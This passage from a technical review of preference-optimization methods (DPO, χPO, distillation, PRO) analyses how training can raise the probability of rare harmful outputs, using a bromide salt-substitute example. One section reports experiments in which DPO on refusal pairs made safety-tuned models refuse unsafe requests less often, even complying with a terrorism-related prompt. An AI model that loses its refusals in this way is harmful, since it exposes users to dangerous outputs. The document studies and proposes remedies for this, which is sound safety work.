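$$\sqrt{C_\pi}\;\varepsilon \le \beta C_\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

So if the algorithm maximizes the predicted reward minus $\beta C_\pi$, the true average reward can't fall below the value it finds by more than $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy it chooses and $\pi^*$ any policy we would like to match. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalized objective,

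$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}\;\varepsilon + \beta C_{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

where $J$ now stands for plain average reward, without a KL term. The coverage of $\hat\pi$ has dropped out, and only the coverage of $\pi^*$ remains. If the reference model recommends herbs 60% of the time, the policy that always recommends herbs has $C_{\pi^*} \approx 1.7$. With the best $\beta$, the shortfall is at most 0.26, even though the reward model is wrong about bromide by 100 points.

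That result is good for average reward but only modest for the tail. Bromide is 100 points worse than herbs, so a policy with a shortfall of 0.26 could still recommend bromide 0.26% of the time, or 2,600 times as often as the reference model.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO, so the method needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy. They call it chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, because the chi-squared divergence equals $(C_\pi - 1)/2$.

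Other penalties have exact solutions like the one behind DPO. Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and consider a penalty of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$ with $f$ convex. If we maximize the average reward minus this penalty, subject to the probabilities summing to one, then at the optimum

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + \lambda(x),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels when we compare two responses. For reverse KL, $f(z) = z\log z$, and the result is DPO's log ratio.

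For the chi-squared divergence, $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and $f'(z) = z - 1$. This causes a problem for responses with low rewards, because the equation may require a negative $z$. The true optimum gives such responses a probability of zero, and the equation no longer holds for them. Adding the KL penalty back solves this, since the logarithm keeps every ratio positive. The sum of the two penalties has the derivative

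$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

which replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big).$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and dispreferred responses. The clip limits the gap to between $-2R$ and $2R$. All true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, so true gaps never exceed $R$ in size. The clip therefore does not change correct values, but it stops training from widening a gap beyond $2R$.

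Theorem 3.1 is the sample-based version of the bound above. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ and up to constant factors,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta C_{\pi^*} + \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training can choose from, and $V$ is the largest gap between implicit rewards under any policy in $\Pi$. $\Pi$ must include the exact optimum for the true reward. If $\beta$ suits the policy we want to match, the whole bound shrinks like $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}/n}$. Song and colleagues' bound for DPO instead multiplies the error by a constant that covers every policy.

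The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than another, labellers almost always agree, so the labels are nearly the same whether the gap in reward is 20 or 100. The factor is about 7 when $R = 1$, but it is $e^{200}$ when rewards range from −90 to 10, and no dataset is large enough for that. The theorem is therefore useful only when rewards are compressed into a narrow range, which prevents a poisonous answer from being scored as enormously worse than a curt one.

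It also depends on every response having a score. Human preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. For general preferences, which allow such cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of the best policy isn't enough. Their proof uses two preference models that agree on every pair the source can produce and disagree about a response it never produces. No algorithm can tell the two apart from the data, so every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/8 on one of them.

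### How far a rare response can rise

The more useful result for rare harms is a limit on individual ratios. At the exact optimum, $r = \beta\phi(z) + \lambda$. Averaging this over the reference model's responses shows that $\lambda$ is at least $-\beta$, because the average of $z$ is 1 and the average of $\log z$ is at most 0. Since no reward exceeds $R$, every response satisfies

$$z + \log z \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

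With a KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. The table applies both limits to a one-in-a-million response when $R = 1$. In the KL column, the reward model scores that response 1 and every other response 0.

| $\beta$ | KL: ratio limit | KL: resulting rate | Chi-squared with KL: ratio limit | Chi-squared with KL: highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 per million | 2 | 2 per million |
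| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 11 | 11 per million |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.8% | 21 | 21 per million |

The KL penalty could be used with a larger $\beta$ than the combined penalty. Raising it to about 0.42 would bring KL's limit down to 11, but would also weaken training on common responses. Suppose the reference model recommends herbs 60% of the time and gives the curt answer 40% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. KL with $\beta = 0.42$ raises the rate of herb answers to 94%, while the combined penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 99.98%. The chi-squared term has little effect on common responses because their ratios can't be large (the ratio for herbs can't exceed 1/0.6).

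Huang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four responses. The reference model gives a familiar response with a reward of 1/2 half the time, and a poor one with a reward of 0 almost half the time. The other two responses are rare, each with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the dataset. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the two candidate reward models differ on which is which.

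With $n = 1{,}000$, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward models then fit equally well, and training may select the wrong one. The table shows what happens in that case.

| Penalty | Rare bad response | Familiar response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta = 0.032$ | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| KL, $\beta = 0.145$ (best for this prompt) | 3% | 94% | 0.47 |
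| Chi-squared with KL, $\beta = 0.032$ | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.50 |

A well-chosen KL penalty does reasonably well here. To rule out every $\beta$, the proof adds a second prompt on which the best response leads by only a small margin. A large $\beta$ favours that response too weakly, and a small $\beta$ makes the bad response on the first prompt common. For any $\beta$, the KL method's shortfall is therefore at least on the order of $1/\log n$ with constant probability. The shortfall for χPO is on the order of $1/\sqrt n$. Halving $1/\sqrt n$ takes four times as many pairs, while halving $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of pairs.

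### From a ratio limit to a tail guarantee

Suppose that a policy never gives any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference model. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful responses gives

$$\pi(\text{harm} \mid x) \le C\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{harm} \mid x).$$

This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which responses are harmful and the dataset contains none of them. With $C = 11$, if the reference model recommends bromide once in a million answers, the trained model can recommend it at most 11 times in a million.

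The same limit applies to CVaR. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of the policy's outputs can contain each response at most $C$ times as often, relative to $\alpha$, as the reference model gives it. So

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/C}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $C = 11$, the worst 1% of the policy's outputs are on average no worse than the worst 0.09% of the reference model's. This is a full tail guarantee, and it holds even if the reward model is completely wrong about bromide.

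The guarantee still only limits how much more harmful training can make the model. $C$ can't be below 1, so the limit never falls below the reference model's rate of harm. If the reference model recommends bromide once in a thousand answers, a limit of 11 times that rate permits 1.1%. Developers also need an upper limit on the reference model's rate, which is a separate measurement problem.

A trained policy may not satisfy the limit. The derivation covers the exact optimum for a bounded reward, but χPO minimizes a loss on a finite set of pairs, and that loss depends only on the gap in $\phi$ within each pair. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the policy that recommends herbs 90% of the time and bromide 0.1% of the time has the same χPO loss as one that recommends herbs 9.6% of the time, gives the curt answer 0.4% of the time and recommends bromide 90% of the time.

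Theorem 3.1 excludes the second policy by assumption. The theorem requires that the implicit rewards of any two responses, including unseen ones, differ by at most $V$, and this policy's implicit reward for bromide is about 900 points above those of the other responses. The guarantee also holds for a trained policy that meets this limit, because some response always has a ratio of at most 1, so no other response can have a ratio above $1 + V/\beta$. But the clip in the loss acts only on collected pairs, so it doesn't enforce the limit elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing it for a whole set of policies would mean checking all pairs of response probabilities, which may be impractical.

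They also analyse a two-stage version that avoids the problem. It trains an explicit reward model, whose scores are easy to clip, and then optimizes the policy with the chi-squared penalty. Their theorem for this version doesn't involve $V$. The labels are still collected offline, but the policy is trained online, on responses it generates itself. The penalty therefore takes effect when the policy samples a response that has become too common. At a rate of 1%, bromide would turn up about once in a hundred samples, each time with a ratio of 10,000.

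Long responses also make the ratio limit hard to set. If a policy raises the probability of every token in a 100-token answer from 0.90 to 0.99, the whole answer becomes about 14,000 times as likely. That could be a harmless improvement in consistency, but a ratio limit of 11 would prevent it. A limit loose enough to permit it would also allow the probability of a harmful response to rise from one in a million to 1.4%. The guarantee is therefore strongest when training needs to change the policy only slightly.

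### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries on 512 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, with standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
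|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about the same, with no clear difference, at the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass over the data. DPO deteriorates with longer training and collapses when the penalty is weak, while χPO mostly maintains its performance. χPO also stays closer to the reference model in KL divergence at the same $\beta$.

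The experiments in this table used a modified version of the theorem's method. Ratios between long responses can be large enough to make training unstable, so the experiments replaced $z + \log z$ with $z^a + \gamma\log z$ and tuned both $a$ and $\gamma$. DPO didn't get this extra tuning. Most runs used $a = 1/4$, which still gives some protection against poor coverage but makes the limit on rare responses far looser. With $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 1$, as in the one-pass run, the ratio limit rises from 21 to about 16,000.

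The experiment also measures typical quality. Each model wrote one summary per prompt by always choosing the most likely next token, so the comparison couldn't reveal a change in rare outputs.

### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler form of pessimism adds ordinary supervised training to DPO. Three groups proposed versions of it in 2024, including Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. The extra term rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference model's responses:

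$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(y \mid x)].$$

Apart from a constant, the new term is $\gamma$ times the forward KL, which is how Fisch and colleagues write it.

If the policy can be any distribution, the forward KL alone determines how probability is divided between labelled and unseen responses, because scaling the probabilities of all labelled responses by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The forward KL is lowest when each unseen response keeps exactly its reference probability. In the salt example, the exact optimum would leave bromide at 0.1%, however low the DPO loss became.

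But a model can move away from this optimum with little increase in loss. As the first table shows, raising bromide from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.01 to the forward KL. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a training run could therefore end within 0.001 of the minimum loss with bromide at 1%. The increase in loss would be about the same if bromide had started at one in a billion. Developers also have to estimate the term from samples, which would rarely include bromide.

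Huang and colleagues prove that, for restricted sets of policies, the method can fail even at its exact optimum. In their four-response example, two candidate reward models each produce one policy. One policy makes the good rare response common, and the other makes the bad rare response common. The reference model gives both rare responses the same probability, so the supervised term has the same value for both policies and doesn't help choose between them.

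The method fails here because the set contains only two reward models. If the set also contained their average, the method would choose that average, which scores both rare responses at 1/2, the same as the familiar response. Each rare response would then stay at about 0.1%. Existing proofs for the method assume a convex set, which contains the average of any two of its members. The reward functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent don't form a convex set, but those of a very large network might come close to forming one. The proof of this failure therefore doesn't establish how badly the method fails in practice.

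### Worst cases over a set of reward models

Fisch and colleagues also bring back an explicit reward model without reinforcement learning. Their distillation loss trains the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the gap between a reward model's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

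Unlike in DPO, the target gap is finite even when all labellers agree. The pairs also need no human labels, so developers could write harmful responses on purpose, include them in the pairs, and use the reward model to score them. But the loss still depends only on ratios within pairs. The proof that it recovers the RLHF optimum requires training pairs that cover every possible response, and if no pair contains bromide, the scaling argument applies again.

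To allow for a wrong reward model, they use a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible ones and maximize the policy's result under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference model's reward stops a reward model from dominating just because all its scores are low. If the set of reward models is too small, it may not contain a good approximation to the true reward, and if it is too large, the policy can hardly move from the reference model.

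Their Theorem 2 turns this into an offline problem. Each reward model in the set has its own optimal policy, and the solution is the policy with the lowest forward KL from the reference model. This result requires swapping the maximum and the minimum, which again needs a convex set. If the set contains only the two reward models from the four-response example, their optimal policies have the same forward KL, so this rule could select the policy that favours the bad response. The optimal policy for the averaged reward does much better in the worst case, but it isn't among the candidates.

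Fisch and colleagues created a misleading pattern in TL;DR by controlling how often the longer summary won. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, so that the models would score length differently. Pessimistic distillation beat DPO and IPO when the preference data were biased and performed about as well when they weren't. The ensemble worked on a flaw its designers already knew about, but its reward models might all score bromide similarly.

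Such an ensemble takes the worst case over whole reward models. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, take it separately for each response. If $\kappa(y)$ is the uncertainty in a response's estimated reward, the worst case is $\hat r(y) - \kappa(y)$, and the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(y) - \kappa(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

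Unlike a limit on the ratio of policy to reference probability, penalizing uncertainty could push an unseen harmful response below its reference rate. With $\beta = 1$, an uncertainty penalty of 5 makes a response about 150 times rarer relative to responses with no uncertainty.

The value of $\kappa$ comes from a graph in which responses are points and comparisons are links. Responses with few links are more uncertain. But the theorem behind the calculation assumes a connected graph, and a response that no one has compared has no links. Applying the formula to it anyway gives $\kappa = 0$. If labellers compared herbs with the curt answer $N$ times and never compared bromide with anything, herbs and the curt answer would each receive a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, and bromide would receive none.

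Developers could assign a large $\kappa$ to every unseen response instead, but almost everything a language model writes is unseen. A uniform penalty would either cancel out among the unseen responses or push the model towards repeating its training data. To be useful, $\kappa$ would have to be larger for dangerous new responses than for harmless ones, and setting it that way raises the same problem of generalizing to unseen responses.

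Ahmed and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment with safe and risky actions. It violated safety constraints 73% less often than DPO and earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO. In a small test with a language model, the model's accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58%. The test didn't measure responses outside those pairs.

### Constraints on the total, or on the collected pairs

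Guo and colleagues approximate their complete regularizer by grouping all unseen responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the labelled responses' total probability. The resulting method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), needs almost no extra computation.

They prove that the grouped version gives each labelled response the same probability as the complete version. It also fixes the total probability of the unseen group, but not how that total is divided among the responses in it. In the three-response example, bromide is the only unseen response, so the limit of about 0.17% still holds. With real text, the labelled responses to a prompt might have a combined reference probability of 3 in 100,000, leaving nearly all the probability in the unseen group. Bromide could then take any share of the group's probability without affecting the regularizer. Guo and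 colleagues argue that the fixed total prevents endless growth and that most unseen responses start out extremely rare. Neither point limits how much probability one harmful kind of response can gain from harmless ones in the group.

The method does help with typical behaviour. When Pythia-6.9B was trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO stayed stable on both. In a harder test, responses were labelled individually as desired or undesired, and 99% of the desired ones were discarded. PRO's win rate was at first only 5.57%, and its responses contained much repeated and meaningless text. Increasing the weight of the regularizer raised the win rate to 57.21%, slightly above the 53.37% PRO had reached with the full dataset.

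*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that limits changes only on the collected pairs. The method takes regular snapshots of the policy during training. If the probability of a collected response moves outside $1 \pm \epsilon$ times its snapshot value, the loss stops rewarding further movement. Proposition 1 states that if all responses in the dataset stay within this range, the KL divergence from the snapshot is at most about $\epsilon^2/(1-\epsilon)$, which is 0.026 for the paper's setting of $\epsilon = 0.15$.

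This doesn't follow, because KL averages over everything the policy might write. Suppose the snapshot recommends herbs 89.9% of the time, gives the curt answer 10% of the time and recommends bromide 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the first two probabilities by 0.9, which is within the range, raises bromide to 10%, and the KL divergence is 0.37. Since each snapshot resets the range, 14 rounds that each cut the probabilities of the collected responses by 15% could raise bromide to about 90%.

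The objective also includes a KL penalty against the reference model. The penalty would oppose this if it covered everything the policy can write, but the method draws no samples from the policy, so it has to estimate the penalty from collected text. The tests used 400 training pairs from each dataset and models of up to 1 billion parameters. With GPT-2 on the helpful and harmless dialogues, measured drift per token was 0.87, compared with 1.13 for DPO. Liu and colleagues state that the method doesn't address shifts beyond the fixed training set.

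## Experiments on where the probability goes

In the scaling argument, each response's probability can be changed separately. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on other pairs may make the bromide answer rarer or more common. Several groups have tested this by tracking the probabilities of responses outside the dataset during training.

A short formula shows what sharing parameters does. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. A small DPO step on one pair changes the log-probability of any response $y$ to the same prompt by about

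$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, s\, \big\langle g(y),\; g(y_w) - g(y_l) \big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $s$ is a positive weight that is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses training with a more detailed version of this formula.

The loss has no term that controls whether the bromide answer becomes more or less likely, so that depends on how the training generalizes. The dot product for the bromide answer is negative if the changes that favour the herbs answer over the curt one also make the bromide answer less likely, and positive if they make it more likely.

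Even the preferred response can lose probability. For $y = y_w$, the dot product is $\|g(y_w)\|^2 - \langle g(y_w), g(y_l)\rangle$, which is negative when the second term is larger. In the simple softmax model, where each response has its own logit, a step on a single pair always raises the preferred response's probability. So when a model trained on one pair makes the preferred response less likely, the cause must be that responses share parameters.

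Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Small networks with unseen responses

In the eight-by-eight test by Xu and colleagues, where DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, the network received only the prompt's number and returned probabilities for eight numbered responses. The best response to each prompt was the one with the same number. The network had no text from which to learn that one uncovered response was safe and another dangerous. The test therefore shows that training can raise the probability of uncovered responses, but it provides little evidence about how a language model would generalize.

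In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were preferred, four were dispreferred, and two never appeared in the data. The preferred and dispreferred responses each started with a probability of 0.12, which left 0.04 for the two unseen responses combined. DPO at first made the preferred responses more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely. With longer training, both groups lost probability to the unseen responses.

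This effect was mild when the responses in the pairs started out likely, as they would if the model had written them. The probability of the best response then peaked at about 0.6, and little went to the unseen responses. Yan and colleagues also ran versions in which some responses started at a probability of 0.02, to imitate pairs from another source. They note that the toy model exaggerates the problem because it trains on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, whereas language models usually make one pass over the data.

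The paper's explanation is only partly convincing. As a dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the derivative for the preferred response shrinks. But a network adjusts logits, not probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal and opposite, and an appendix to the paper reports that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale. The paper also gives a better explanation, which is that the two responses share many tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

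Cho and colleagues tested several losses on four prompts with four responses each, two of them unseen. DPO failed to suppress some of the unseen responses. A variant called DPOP, which penalizes the policy when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference value, had the same problem. DPO with an added supervised loss and their own method, Bounded DPO, both did better.

Bounded DPO replaces the policy's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture, $\lambda\pi(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. The mixture can't fall to zero, so the policy can't keep reducing the loss just by suppressing the dispreferred response. If training uses a single pair and every step lowers the loss, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. In the salt example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the herb answer would stay above 30%, which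 limits bromide to 70%. If the preferred answer were long and had a tiny reference probability, the limit on bromide would be close to 100%.

Cho and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen 0.5B, for 100 passes over 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset. Under DPO, the combined probability of the two responses in each pair fell, and they infer that probability moved to responses outside the data.

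That inference needs care with real text. In one of Ren and Sutherland's experiments, preferred responses had an average log-probability of about −130 before supervised training, which is a probability of roughly $10^{-56}$. If such a response became a thousand times rarer, it would free almost no probability for other responses. The fall matters only if it indicates that a whole kind of response is becoming rarer, and checking this requires looking at other responses.

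### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using single-token responses. They took prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which asks whether the model agrees with a statement. After brief supervised training on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

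| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
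| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the fall in a preferred token's probability is a poor predictor of harm. In the first test of Llama-3-8B, the third model, it almost stopped producing the exact token "Yes", but the notable gains went to versions of the word with different capitalization or a leading space. The probability of "Sure" fell less, yet tokens with the opposite meaning gained. Such tokens gained when the preferred and dispreferred tokens were similar to each other. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and with base models that had skipped the supervised stage.

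The cause lies in how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, called a hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has its own vector $\mathbf{W}_z$, called an unembedding, and its logit is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l}$, which changes the logit of every token by an amount proportional to

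$$\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\; \mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l} \rangle.$$

Suppose the unembeddings have two dimensions, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). The first dimension stands for agreement, and "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1), which points towards agreement. Its dot products are 0.5 with "Yes", −0.5 with "No" and −1.75 with "Never".

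If the model starts with 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", and training moves $\mathbf{h}$ by twice this difference, the result is 53% "No", 46% "Yes" and 0.3% "Never". "No" is now about 207 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the preference loss has fallen, but the model agrees with the statement almost half the time. This calculation leaves out changes to the unembeddings, which directly favour "No" over "Never" and can outweigh the effect.

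The same could happen with salt substitutes. If labellers prefer a cautious answer to an even more cautious one, the difference between the two answers points away from caution, and the bromide answer may lie in that direction.

### Training a model to refuse

The most worrying result concerns models that developers had already trained to be fairly safe. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and a general reward model chose between responses of the same type.

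After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts, so the models had generalized in the wrong direction. Training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the change.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label only marked which refusal was preferred, and training pushed the model away from the other. The two refusals were so similar that this made the model less likely to refuse at all. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. Gemma-2B-IT refused at first, but DPO could make it comply.

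For prompts like this, the pairs contained no complying answer, so the experiment is close to the bromide case. Both responses in every pair came from the model that Razin and colleagues were about to train, so the experiment also shows that using the model's own responses isn't enough to prevent the problem.

To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity measure from the model's hidden embeddings. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the sum of the embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and $\mathbf{b}$ the same sum for the dispreferred response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

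$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b} \rangle - \|\mathbf{a}\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the expression for the change in the preferred response, with the sign reversed. In the exact formula, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and set them all to one.

If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ both have length 10 and are at right angles, the score is −100. If they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95, it is −5. Doubling the length of $\mathbf{b}$ then raises the score to 90. Almost all embeddings in current models have positive dot products with each other, so long dispreferred responses tend to have high scores. A normalized version of the score corrects for response length.

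The score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues divided UltraFeedback by score into groups of 512 pairs and trained on each group separately. The log-probability of preferred responses rose in the groups with low scores and fell further as the score increased in the others. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the falls.

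In the refusal experiment, the researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised loss while keeping all the pairs also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised the rate less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results to keeping 5%, but when more were kept, DPO lowered the refusal rate again.

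Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so filtering favoured pairs in which a complying answer was marked as worse. Much of its benefit may come from concentrating training on these pairs, which give direct evidence about the harmful kind of response. If the dataset has no such pairs, filtering can remove misleading comparisons but can't supply the missing ones. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models also avoided displacement.

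### Which responses gain

Razin and colleagues say it is hard to describe in general which longer responses will gain probability. Ren and Sutherland offer a partial prediction, which they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an unlikely token, most of the probability it loses goes to the token that was already the most likely.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step lowers the last one. The step reduces that token's logit and raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The table shows the result of one step with a learning rate of 1.

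| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 70% | 80.3% |
| Second token | 20% | 13.9% |
| Third token | 9% | 5.6% |
| Token pushed down | 1% | 0.2% |

The first token's probability rises by more than 10 percentage points, while the last token's falls by only 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the two middle tokens, although the data contains no evidence against them.

DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If both responses are single tokens, the side effects of the two pushes on other logits cancel exactly. In longer responses, they cancel only partly, because the model is predicting from different text once the responses diverge. Squeezing is strongest when the dispreferred response is already unlikely, which is common when another model wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that squeezing intensifies late in training, when DPO has already made the dispreferred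 responses rare.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that weren't in the training data, including rephrasings of both responses in the pair. During DPO, almost everything they tracked became less likely. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes.

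The model predicted each token in that sequence from the preferred response's earlier tokens, not from its own choices, so it wouldn't necessarily write that sequence as a response. The model became much more confident in its top choices, which often differed from the preferred text. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after preference training.

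Squeezing can make rare harmful outputs less likely or more likely. If a safe word is the most likely choice at the point where "sodium" might appear, squeezing makes "sodium" rarer. But if the model has already written text that bromide would most naturally follow, squeezing makes bromide more likely. The overall probability of the bromide answer depends on both kinds of position.

For "No" and "Never", the direction of the unembeddings determined which tokens gained probability, and even tokens that were unlikely at the start could gain. Squeezing doesn't explain this result. Both answers were single tokens, so the side effects cancelled, and "No" lost probability even though it was already the most likely token.

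Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model on both responses in each pair with supervised learning before applying DPO. This makes the dispreferred response more likely, so lowering its probability with DPO has less effect on other outputs. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to those of a model trained in the usual way 69% of the time by ChatGPT and 60% of the time by Claude. They justify the extra training by noting that both responses in a pair are often reasonably good. But if the dispreferred response recommends a poison, the first stage would train the model to recommend it and rely on DPO to reverse that.

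*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow in directions where the loss curves steeply when training pushes down dispreferred responses, and proposes a training method that penalizes this curvature. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes squeezing from two related patterns, one in which both responses in the pair become less likely and another in which already unlikely responses become much less likely still. It also notes that two policies can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

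### When displacement is harmless or useful

Good training should sometimes lower the probability of the preferred response, because that response is only the better of two and the best response may not be in the data.

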